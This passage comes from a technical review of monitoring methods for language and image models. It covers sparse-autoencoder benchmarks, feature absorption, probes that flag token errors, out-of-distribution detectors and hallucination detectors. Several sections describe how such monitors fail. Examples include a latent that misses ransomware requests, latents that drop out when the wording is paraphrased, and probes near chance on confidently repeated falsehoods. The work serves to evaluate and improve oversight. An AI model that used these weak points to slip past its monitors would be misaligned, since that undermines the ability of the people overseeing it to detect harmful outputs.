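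An SAE can score well on both reconstruction and sparsity without having useful latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one latent active at a time, by having a separate latent for each possible activation.

SAEBench covers more than 200 SAEs of seven types, trained for the study and scored on eight measures. Reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict the other scores. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn general and specific concepts at several levels, reconstructed activations less well than some other types. But at typical L0 values they did best on five of the eight measures, including sparse probing, which tests how well one or a few latents can identify a concept.

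The best L0 also depended on the purpose. Sparser SAEs often had latents that were easier to describe, while less sparse ones were better at reconstruction and at keeping some concepts separate. Moderate L0 values sometimes worked best for sparse probing. Kantamneni and colleagues instead found that probing improved steadily as L0 increased, perhaps because their probes combined more latents. A probe that uses 128 latents can combine several that each represent part of a concept, while a single-latent probe relies on one latent to represent all of it.

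Some of these measures may themselves be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them and found that two should not be used:

- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most associated with one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this damages a probe for that class more than probes for other classes.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned a false association, for example between profession and gender, and checks whether removing a few latents corrects it.

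When the test removed 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. At the standard setting of 10 latents, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features, which made it possible to measure how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. The table gives the rank correlation between that match and each score. A good score should have a high positive correlation.

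| Score | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Even at its standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect set of features below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The most reliable score in the audit was a version of sparse probing based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. When Chanin repeated the test on the same SAE with different random seeds, the score varied by only about 0.2%, compared with 23% for TPP at one setting. But it still separated similar SAEs poorly.

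The score that best tracks SAE quality is therefore the one that directly measures prediction on labelled inputs. It can show which of two SAEs supports better probes, but not whether either is better than using no SAE. High probe accuracy also did not require accurate features. On the artificial data, probes with 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every SAE, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79.

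### Better reconstruction, same probes

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a further problem with reconstruction scores. Language models often have a few enormous activation values, which can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score whatever it does elsewhere. If w is the direction's share of the variance, the share left unexplained outside it is larger than the reported share by a factor of about

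$$\frac{1}{1-w}$$

When the main direction holds 99% of the variance (w = 0.99), an SAE that leaves 1% of the variance unexplained could be missing everything outside that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction. A monitor may well depend on the variance outside the main direction, as in the earlier example where a direction with 0.3% of the variance held all the information about the label.

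Delisle and Tan corrected the problem by removing the main direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside the main direction in every model, by up to 33.9%. It also made the latents whose removal did the most damage much more consistent between training runs. Before this change, 47 of the top 50 such latents in GPT-2 had no match in another run.

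The corrected SAEs were better by the usual measures, but not clearly better for prediction on single inputs. The average accuracy of probes using 20 latents on four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model, with changes on single tasks ranging from −2.44 to +3.13 points. Only about 1% of the original latents helped rebuild the main direction, and a probe that selects latents by their relation to the label could probably ignore most of these.

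### Latents that stay silent

Sparsity can also cause a latent to miss particular inputs. Feature absorption happens when one concept implies another, as "the word is *short*" implies "the word starts with S". Suppose an SAE has a latent for each, with perpendicular directions w and s of length 1, and the activation for "short" is w + s. Reconstructing it takes both latents, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. If training turns the "short" latent's direction to match that of w + s, keeping its length at 1, that latent can reconstruct the activation alone with a value of √2 (about 1.41). This lowers the sparsity penalty without making the reconstruction worse, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent then does not activate on "short".

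Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that might be active on 95% of words starting with S and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Its most active examples would all be correct, and its average score would be high. A latent for malware requests could fail in the same way. If 5% of malware requests were for ransomware, and a separate ransomware latent absorbed the malware concept on those requests, a monitor that watched only the malware latent would catch 95% of malware requests but none of the ransomware requests.

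The missing information is still in the activations, and the standard test for absorption relies on this. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) explain in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* that researchers train an ordinary probe to identify a word's first letter and look for words where the probe is right but the main latents for that letter are inactive. The researchers then check whether another latent is active and points in the probe's direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent.

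A probe that combines many latents can also give weight to the ransomware latent, but only if its training data include ransomware requests. Reducing absorption in the SAE itself would be safer. Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs (those with a lower L0), so here too more sparsity made things worse. Absorption also increased with the number of latents for most types of SAE, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

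However, raising L0 has a drawback for monitors that watch single latents. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and looked at rare latents, those active on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors. Rare latents stayed active 64.5% of the time with 32 latents allowed per token, but only 49.7% of the time with 128, even though reconstruction improved. Common latents were much more stable.

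This happens because many latents score close to the TopK cutoff, so a small change in wording can push one below it. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it only 0.6% of the time. Some rare latents may represent particular words, in which case dropping out after a paraphrase is correct. But a latent for a rare kind of attack should not depend on the attacker's phrasing.

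A higher L0 reduces absorption but makes rare latents less stable, and an operator cannot tell from a dataset-wide average which problem affects a given input. A latent's distance from the cutoff is available for each input, so a monitor could treat latents near the cutoff as uncertain instead of on or off. Huang and colleagues used this distance to predict which latents would drop out, not which decisions were bad, so its value in a monitor still has to be tested.

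## Comparisons across many trained models

SAE comparisons keep the language model fixed, so they cannot show whether some models are easier to monitor than others. To find out, researchers have to apply the same kind of monitor to many trained models and check which model properties go with better results. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, did this for 26 language models, using a probe that predicts where a model guesses the next word badly.

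### Errors that confidence does not reveal

A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Its confidence is the highest probability it gave to any token. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 80% at two places in a text. At one place that word does come next, and the loss is 0.22. At the other, the next word is one to which the model gave a probability of 1%, and the loss is 4.6. A monitor that reads only the confidence cannot tell the two places apart. Carmichael tested whether a linear probe on the residual stream can, using text from Wikipedia, and trained the probe in three steps:

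1. Fit a linear formula that predicts each token's loss from the model's confidence and the activation norm, which is the length of the activation vector.
2. Label each token by whether its loss is higher or lower than the formula predicts.
3. Train the probe to predict this label from the activations at one layer.

The probe's score on new text is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what other quantities explain. Carmichael ranks the tokens by each quantity, then uses the ranks of the confidence and the norm to predict the ranks of the probe's scores s and of the losses ℓ. The partial correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of prediction errors:

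$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \mathrm{corr}(r_s, r_\ell)$$

If the confidence c is the only control, this equals

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \frac{\rho_{s\ell} - \rho_{sc}\,\rho_{\ell c}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{sc}^2)(1-\rho_{\ell c}^2)}}$$

Suppose the probe's scores have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the loss and −0.6 with the confidence, and the rank correlation between loss and confidence is −0.7. Controlling for confidence, the partial correlation between the scores and the loss has a numerator of 0.5 − (−0.6)(−0.7) = 0.08 and comes to only 0.14.

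Carmichael calls the partial correlation the model's observability. In GPT-2 small, the raw correlation was 0.514 and the partial correlation was 0.289. Across 14 models, the two controls removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation. A study that reports only a probe's raw performance may therefore credit the probe with information that the output probabilities already provide.

Stricter controls lowered GPT-2's score further. Adding the entropy of the output probabilities reduced it to 0.211. Adding the predictions of a small neural network, trained to estimate the loss from the last layer's activations, reduced it to 0.140. The probe therefore uses some information from a middle layer that this network could not recover from the last layer. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.01, so the remaining signal is real but weak.

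### Sparsity, variance and the probe's direction

Carmichael also tried four simple, training-free statistics of a token's activations on GPT-2 small. The share of active units, a direct measure of activation sparsity, had a partial correlation of −0.057 with the loss, and the entropy of the activations had a partial correlation of −0.110. The probe had a partial correlation of 0.282 at the same layer.

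The other two statistics were the activation norm, at −0.002, and the sum of the squared activations, at −0.010. These results are less informative than they look, because the test removes whatever the norm explains, and the sum of squares ranks tokens in the same order as the norm. Both were therefore almost certain to be near zero.

The main directions of variance were also a poor guide to the probe's direction. The cosine between the probe's direction and the first principal component was 0.002 (0 means a right angle), and the ten leading components captured only 3.7% of the probe's direction. Carmichael concludes that standard dimensionality reduction would miss the signal, much as in the earlier two-direction example. That is plausible, but the angles alone do not prove it, because a small weight on a direction with very high variance can still contribute a lot to the score.

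A probe on the 24,576 latents of an SAE scored 0.255, compared with 0.288 for a probe on the raw activations. Carmichael attributes the lower score to the SAE's training, which rewards reconstruction and therefore favours high-variance directions. This agrees with the results of Kantamneni and colleagues.

### The Pythia models

The most interesting result comes from Pythia, a family of open language models that share the same training data, tokeniser and most of the training recipe. The table shows each model's observability with and without the extra control for what a small network can recover from the last layer.

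| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Observability | With last-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicate texts removed | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
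| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, while the rest score between 0.21 and 0.38. Size does not explain the gap, because the 1B model scores 0.246 and is between the low-scoring 410M and 1.4B models in size. Depth alone does not explain it either, because the models with 32 and 36 layers do better than those with 24. Reading a different layer did not raise the low scores, and replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised them only slightly.

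The low-scoring models are also no worse at predicting text. The 1.4B model ended training with a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 18.4, better than the 1B model's 20.6. Both models had an observability of about 0.3 early in training, but it fell below 0.14 by step 16,000 of 143,000, while their perplexity kept improving. The 1B model's observability later recovered, while the 1.4B model's ended near 0.11. So a model can lose a signal needed for monitoring while it gets better at its task, although the 1B model shows that the loss need not be permanent.

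Carmichael claims in the title that architecture determines observability, but the evidence is weaker than the clean split in the table suggests. The two lowest-scoring sizes, 410M and 1.4B, are the only Pythia models with 24 layers or 16 heads, so, as Carmichael acknowledges, the experiment cannot separate the effects of depth and head count. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also match each other in both layers and heads. If architecture had no effect, one of these two matching pairs would still take the bottom two places about 7% of the time (2 of 28 possible pairs). The second 1.4B run shows that the low score is repeatable, but it doesn't add a new size to the comparison.

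The scores also change a lot during training. At step 64,000 the 1.4B model's score was back at 0.214, higher than the 2.8B model's final score. A measurement at that step would have put the 1.4B model in the other group.

Other families do not follow the same rule. Llama's 1B model scored 0.286, but its 3B and 8B models, which have 28 and 32 layers, scored 0.091 and 0.093. Mistral 7B has the same depth, width and head count as the 8B Llama model, yet it scored 0.313. The Qwen 2.5 models stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 from 0.5B to 32B parameters. An engineer therefore could not predict from a new model's depth and head count whether this probe will work on it.

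The score also depends on the text used to train the probe. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia scored 0.255 on Wikipedia and 0.191 on ordinary web text. A probe trained directly on the web text scored −0.029, even though the Wikipedia probe's score meant that a signal was present. Carmichael suggests that the noisier text produces noisier labels. A low score can therefore mean that training failed to find a signal that the model has. Carmichael ruled out some versions of this problem for the low-scoring models by using more training tokens and several probe settings, but a probe trained on different text might still find a signal in them.

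### How many errors the probe adds

Carmichael tested how useful the signal is in practice by flagging the same share of tokens with the probe as with low confidence, then counting the errors that only the probe flagged. An error here is any token whose loss is above the median, so half of all tokens are errors. The table gives the share of all errors that only the probe flagged, at three flag rates.

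| Model | Observability | 5% flagged | 10% flagged | 20% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 7.3% | 11.4% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.288 | 6.9% | 10.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.255 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.214 | 6.3% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | 5.9% | 9.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.6% |

Flagging tokens at random also catches some errors that confidence misses. Carmichael calculates that on GPT-2 small, random flags would add 13.0% at the 20% flag rate, compared with the probe's 14.9%, so the probe's advantage over random flagging is 1.9 percentage points. At the 10% rate, it is 2.7 points.

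In a text of 1,000 tokens, 500 would count as errors. The random figure implies that confidence catches about 175 of them with its 200 flags. Adding 200 flags from the probe would catch about 75 more, and adding 200 random flags would catch 65 more. An even fairer comparison would let confidence flag as many tokens as the two monitors flag together. Carmichael reports that confidence is more precise than the probe at every flag rate tested, so lowering the confidence monitor's threshold might be a better use of the extra flags.

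Observability ranks these six models well. At the 10% flag rate, ranking them by errors added gives the same order as ranking them by observability, except that the two Qwen models swap places. But the differences in errors added are small. Llama 3.1 8B has just over a third of Qwen 2.5 7B's observability, yet its probe adds almost exactly the same share of errors.

Carmichael also used the Wikipedia probes, without further training, to flag wrong answers to questions about passages, medicine and common misconceptions. At a 20% flag rate, the probe added between 10.9% and 13.4% of the errors in seven of nine tests, and 4.1% and 6.6% in the other two. Carmichael did not calculate what random flags would add on these tasks and does not claim that the probe beats them. The probe may not beat them, since random flags added 13.0% on GPT-2's text.

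When a model confidently repeated a common falsehood, the probe performed close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 in three models. This is because the probe's target is token loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can write a familiar falsehood, or working malware, with a low loss on every token. Observability is also an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a model could score high even if the probe gives no warning on the few tokens that matter.

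### Detecting unusual images

The best evidence that global geometry is related to monitoring comes from image models. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) studies a monitor that flags out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike anything in a model's normal data. For instance, a classifier of animals and household objects might receive a close-up of a fabric, and its answer would be meaningless.

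The monitor works on the vector z that the model computes for an image. From ordinary labelled images, it first estimates the average vector μ_k of each class k, and one covariance matrix Σ for how images vary around their class averages. It then measures the new image's squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$D(z) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

The inverse matrix makes a deviation of a given size raise the score more in directions where ordinary images vary little. Suppose a class average is at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first direction and 0.25 along the second. The point (2, 0) has an unremarkable score of 4/4 = 1, while (0, 2) has a score of 4/0.25 = 16. The monitor is therefore sensitive to the low-variance directions that compression to leading components would discard. In one vision transformer, Janiak and colleagues found that the best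 detection came mainly from those directions.

This per-input monitor needs no examples of unusual images, but how well it works depends heavily on the model. Janiak and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as the ordinary data and five other image collections as the unusual data. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the average false-positive rate ranged from 25.3% to 45.7% across 12 models. More accurate classifiers were not reliably better, even when accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points.

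Janiak and colleagues then looked for properties of the ordinary images' vectors that are associated with good detection. They settled on the product of two measures.

**Local intrinsic dimensionality** describes how many directions the data spread out in around a typical point. On a line, doubling the distance from a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a plane, it quadruples the number. The measure turns this growth rate into a dimension, 1 for the line and 2 for the plane. If r_j is the distance from z to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

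$$\mathrm{LID}_k(z) = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_j(z)}{r_k(z)}\right]^{-1}$$

For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms are −1.39, −0.69 and 0. Their average is −0.69, so the estimate is 1.44. Janiak and colleagues used 50 neighbours and averaged the result over the dataset.

**The within-class spectral slope** describes how quickly variance falls from one direction to the next among images of the same class. It is the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the eigenvalues of Σ. For eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each logarithm is 0.69 lower than the one before, so the slope's magnitude is 0.69. A steep slope means images of the same class differ along only a few directions.

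Janiak and colleagues report that a lower product of the two measures strongly predicts better detection across models and versions of the detector, and that neither measure was enough by itself. Simpler geometric measures, including the participation ratio, were related to detection in ways that depended on the detector, so no one kind of geometry made a model easy to monitor by every method. Detection depended mostly on the spread within classes when the detector compared an image with its class relative to the data as a whole, and mostly on the overall shape of the data when the detector ignored classes.

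The explanation for the product is less convincing than the correlation. Janiak and colleagues argue that a model with few local dimensions needs very tight classes for reliable detection, while a model with more can manage with looser classes because an unusual image has more ways to stand out. They also interpret a steep slope as a sign of tight classes. If so, more dimensions and a steeper slope should both help detection, and a higher product should be better, not a lower one.

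They also used the product to improve the detector, by rescaling each vector before measuring distances:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^{\beta}}$$

Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and setting β = 1 scales it to length 1, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Janiak and colleagues calculated the product for values of β between −2 and 2 and picked a value at a pronounced peak or trough, without looking at any unusual images. The table gives the average false-positive rates for the 12 models.

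| Rescaling | Standard distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (β = 0) | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Length 1 (β = 1) | 36.0% | 36.1% |
| β chosen from geometry | 35.3% | 35.8% |

Choosing β from geometry improved results by less than a percentage point over always using a length of 1. It was most useful for avoiding cases where rescaling to length 1 made results worse. In one large vision transformer, that rescaling raised the false-positive rate from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the geometric rule avoided the increase.

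The rule usually picked the β with the highest product, even though lower products were associated with better detection across models. Janiak and colleagues point out that a relationship across models need not hold when one adjusts a single model. They also fitted a more complicated geometric formula to how much the detector's scores vary between ordinary images as β changes. For the typical model, the formula's rank correlation with that variation was 0.54, but the interquartile range across models was 0.67, so it worked well for some models and poorly for others.

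### Forecasting failure on new classes

A good geometric measure might also predict how useful a model's activations will be for a task nobody has tried yet. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare such measures to cholesterol levels, which helped doctors forecast heart disease before anyone understood the biology. They trained image classifiers on one set of classes, such as the ten in the CIFAR-10 dataset, then measured how accurately linear probes trained on the classifiers' final features could recognise different classes, such as those in CIFAR-100.

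Their preferred markers describe the cloud of vectors that the images of one class produce. Effective dimension is roughly how many directions of the cloud matter for telling classes apart, and effective radius is how widely it spreads. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the clouds are arranged in a way that makes them easier to separate. For P classes, the theory behind these markers combines them into the number of random directions one needs to keep the classes linearly separable at least half the time:

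$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

With two classes, a dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.5, the number is 20 / (0.5 × 2) = 20. Halving the dimension to 5 halves the number to 10, so a lower dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate.

For new classes, the relationship with dimension reversed, and networks with a lower effective dimension did worse. Networks with a lower utility also did worse. Chou and colleagues think that such networks have specialised too much in the classes they were trained on and discarded information needed for other classes. This result is further evidence against treating low dimension as a general sign that a representation is easy to read, and it agrees with the results of Garrido and colleagues on effective rank.

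Chou and colleagues also included activation sparsity among their markers. Sparsity, covariance and accuracy on the original classes were much less closely related to performance on new classes than the geometric markers. Some networks had nearly identical accuracy on the original classes but very different accuracy on new ones.

Chou and colleagues then tested the markers on 20 image architectures for which the PyTorch library offers two sets of trained weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, but the older weights did better on new data where they had a higher effective dimension and utility. This is a demanding test, because the two sets came from different training recipes and they had found the pattern in other, smaller networks.

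A linear probe classifies one image at a time, so this experiment is closer to monitoring than most work on global geometry. However, the markers predict the probe's average accuracy on ordinary object classes, not which images it will misclassify.

### Effective rank and training choices

Geometry can also appear to predict performance because the same training choices affect both. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, tested this by training 108 small language models while varying their size, the amount of data, the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They measured the effective rank of each model's output matrix, which converts the final activation vector into a score for each possible token. Their measure is based on entropy:

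$$\mathcal{R}(W) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

where the σ are the singular values of the matrix. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 3 and 1 give about 1.75.

Models with a higher effective rank generally had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the models with 28 million parameters, some with nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Among those with 4 million, the range was 10% to 80%. Larger batches consistently raised the rank without reliably improving performance. Lower weight decay reduced the rank but had no consistent effect on performance.

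Earlier researchers had blamed low rank for the way small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model that matched the 14-million-parameter Pythia model except in how its attention layers are arranged. It neither got worse nor lost rank. When they trained it with less data and smaller batches, its rank fell a long way, but its loss did not rise. Low rank therefore cannot be enough to cause this decline.

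Models with a very low effective rank did degrade most when the researchers compressed them after training by storing their weights less precisely. But a model's ordinary loss indicated how well it would predict unfamiliar text better than its rank did, and neither reliably predicted how well it would learn from further training on code. The effective rank of the final activations varied little between models and did not explain their performance either. Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing such measures only between models trained under matched settings.

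Other comparisons found much stronger correlations. Across 52 pretrained ImageNet models from 13 architecture families, the effective dimension of the output had a partial correlation of 0.75 with accuracy after controlling for model capacity. Across 15 language models, effective dimension had a correlation of 0.69 with accuracy at classifying news articles, while model size had almost none.

These results do not directly contradict those of Kulkarni and colleagues, who measured a weight matrix rather than activations and mostly tested how well models predict text. But pretrained models from different families also differ in their data, training methods and design, and controlling for capacity does not remove those differences. Kulkarni and colleagues deliberately varied the training settings and found that this could change the rank without a matching change in performance. Their results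 are better evidence about whether raising the rank would improve a model. The correlations may be good enough for choosing among existing image classifiers.

Neither set of results concerns a monitor. Higher accuracy is valuable, but it can also make each of a monitor's flags less trustworthy, as with Llama's medical answers.

### Choosing a model and catching a decision

A number computed once for a whole model would give every decision the same score if used as a monitor, so its AUROC would be exactly 0.5. This is true even if the number perfectly predicts which models are easiest to monitor.

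A geometric measure could still be very useful for choosing a model. In tests by Janiak and colleagues, the standard detector had a false-positive rate of 45.7% on one vision transformer and 25.3% on a larger one with more pretraining data. A developer who used such a measure to choose the second model would avoid nearly half of the false alarms. The developer would still need each image's Mahalanobis distance to decide which images to flag, and could not tell from the geometry which of those flags were false.

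Geometric measures are most useful when a developer has no labelled failures. With labelled failures, the developer can measure the monitor's error rates on each candidate model directly instead of forecasting them. Carmichael's observability is a measurement of this kind, because computing it requires training the probe and comparing its scores with the loss on each token. The geometric measures of Janiak and colleagues and of Chou and colleagues need only ordinary images with class labels, so a developer could calculate them before seeing any unusual input.

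A convincing test of such a forecast needs models that were not used to find the relationship. Chou and colleagues ran this kind of test for accuracy on new classes. For a monitor that detects wrong or harmful answers, the same test would use geometry to predict the monitor's true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate on a new set of models, and then measure the actual rate.

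## Measurements made on the single input

Researchers can compute sparsity, rank and dimension for a single answer or text as well as averaging them over a dataset, and a monitor can use the result directly as a score. Most of these scores need no labelled failures, which would help where failures are rare. Carmichael's simple activation statistics on GPT-2 tokens were of this kind and failed, but other single-input measures have done better, at least in their first tests.

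### True answers and their neighbours

Janiak and colleagues averaged local intrinsic dimensionality over a whole set of images. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang had already used it to judge single answers in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024). They had Llama-2 models answer questions and recorded the activation vector at the last token of each answer, in one middle layer. They then estimated the local dimension from each vector's distances to those of other answers, much as Janiak and colleagues did, but left the furthest neighbour out of the average because its logarithmic term is always zero.

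Suppose an answer has three neighbours at distances 2, 5 and 10. The logarithms of 10/2 and 10/5 are 1.61 and 0.69. Their average is 1.15, and the dimension is its reciprocal, about 0.9. If the distances are 8, 9 and 10, the logarithms are 0.22 and 0.11, and the dimension is about 6.1. The dimension is high when most neighbours are nearly as far away as the furthest one, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

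Yin and colleagues expected true answers to have lower dimensions than false ones. They reasoned that true answers resemble human writing, which is well structured, while a false answer mixes a human prompt with something the model made up. In their tests, the estimated dimension was about 8.7 for true answers to trivia questions and 12.0 for false ones. For conversational questions about a passage, it was 14.0 for true answers and 16.1 for false ones. True answers had lower dimensions in both datasets, as expected, but true answers about passages typically had higher dimensions than false answers to trivia questions. A threshold that worked for trivia would therefore flag most true answers about passages.

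The table gives the average AUROC for detecting false answers on four datasets. Semantic entropy is a confidence measure. The model answers the same question ten times, and the score is high if the answers have many different meanings.

| Method | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.614 | 0.618 |
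| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.540 | 0.576 |

The method needs no labels, but it needs other answers for comparison. Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours for each answer. Taking these neighbours from a different dataset lowered the AUROC only slightly in most cases.

The same study shows that a quantity can behave differently for single inputs than for whole models. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to follow instructions, the average dimension of its activations tended to rise along with its accuracy, and the two dipped together. For a single answer, however, a higher dimension suggested that the answer was false. Someone who knew only how average dimension related to accuracy would have taken a higher dimension as a sign that an answer was true.

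The labels are also a problem. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, was above 0.5. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches, so the usual formula gives 0.29 and this correct answer counts as false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that such labels make hallucination detectors look better than they are, and that answer length can work as well as a complex detector. Yin and colleagues report that their results held under other ways of labelling answers, but later tests on newer models were much less favourable.

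### The layer and the token

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, tested local intrinsic dimension on two newer models and five question sets. They accepted exact matches with the reference answer as correct and had a language model judge the rest. They compared the method with confidence measures and with probes, which in this study were small neural networks trained on 9,000 labelled answers. Each method used the last token of either the whole answer or its first sentence. The table gives average AUROCs.

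| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, whole answer | Llama 3.1 8B, first sentence | Mistral 7B, whole answer | Mistral 7B, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| Probe, layer chosen by gradient consistency | 0.603 | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| Probe, layer of highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.850 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
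| Probe, layer of first lasting peak in dimension | 0.725 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.869 |

(Predictive entropy measures how unlikely the model's sampled answers were, by its own probabilities.)

The trained probes did far better than local intrinsic dimension, which did little better than guessing. This reverses the ranking Yin and colleagues found. The models, labels and classifiers all changed between the two studies, so it is hard to attribute the reversal to any one of them. One likely cause is the rule for choosing a layer. Yin and colleagues take the layer just after the one where the summed dimension is highest, and on the newer models this was often far from the layer where the method worked best.

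The choice of token mattered just as much. For example, Llama answered a question about where in Missouri a radio station was with the Ozark Mountains, then repeated this until it reached the length limit. The last token of such an answer falls in the middle of a repetition. Probing at the end of the first sentence instead raised the best probe's AUROC on Llama from 0.725 to 0.875. Mistral usually stopped after one sentence, so its probe improved much less.

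Wang, Cao and colleagues did use a dataset-wide property, intrinsic dimension, to choose which layer the probe should read. They estimated it for each layer from the distances between every answer's vector and its two nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances averages 1/d, so an average of 0.1 indicates about ten dimensions. The estimate typically had one peak in the middle of the network and another, often higher, near the output. They chose the first peak not followed by a steady rise to a higher value. They think this peak reflects the meaning of the text and the later one reflects its wording.

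On whole answers, picking the layer with the highest effective rank gave average AUROCs of 0.686 for Llama and 0.739 for Mistral, while picking the first lasting peak gave 0.725 and 0.853. A developer with labels can instead train a probe on every layer and keep the one with the lowest validation loss, which gave 0.725 and 0.846, so the first-peak rule added almost nothing on questions. It helped more with detecting unfaithful summaries, where it raised the average from 0.591 to 0.608 on Llama and from 0.712 to 0.771 on Mistral.

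The dimension of a dataset can therefore help a developer decide where to put a monitor, even though the dimension around a single answer was a poor monitor in the same models. The single-sample measure seems more promising in image generation. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that faulty images have inflated local dimensions. Diffusion models create images by gradually removing noise. The performance of a filter based on this measure varied widely with the noise level at which the researchers measured the dimension, so someone has to choose the right noise level, as with the layer and the token.

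### The rank of one text

The D-Score, which Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) propose in a paper of that name, does not need neighbours. The language model reads a text once, and the activation vectors of its T tokens at one layer form the columns of a matrix H. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of this matrix measure how strongly the text's activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The D-Score counts the directions that are not much weaker than the strongest:

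$$D_\tau(x) = \#\left\{\, i : \frac{\sigma_1(H)}{\sigma_i(H)} \le \tau \,\right\}$$

If the singular values are 10, 6, 4 and 1 and τ is 3, the ratios are 1, 1.7, 2.5 and 10, so the D-Score is 3. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves the score unchanged. The detector flags a text as containing a hallucination if its D-Score exceeds a threshold.

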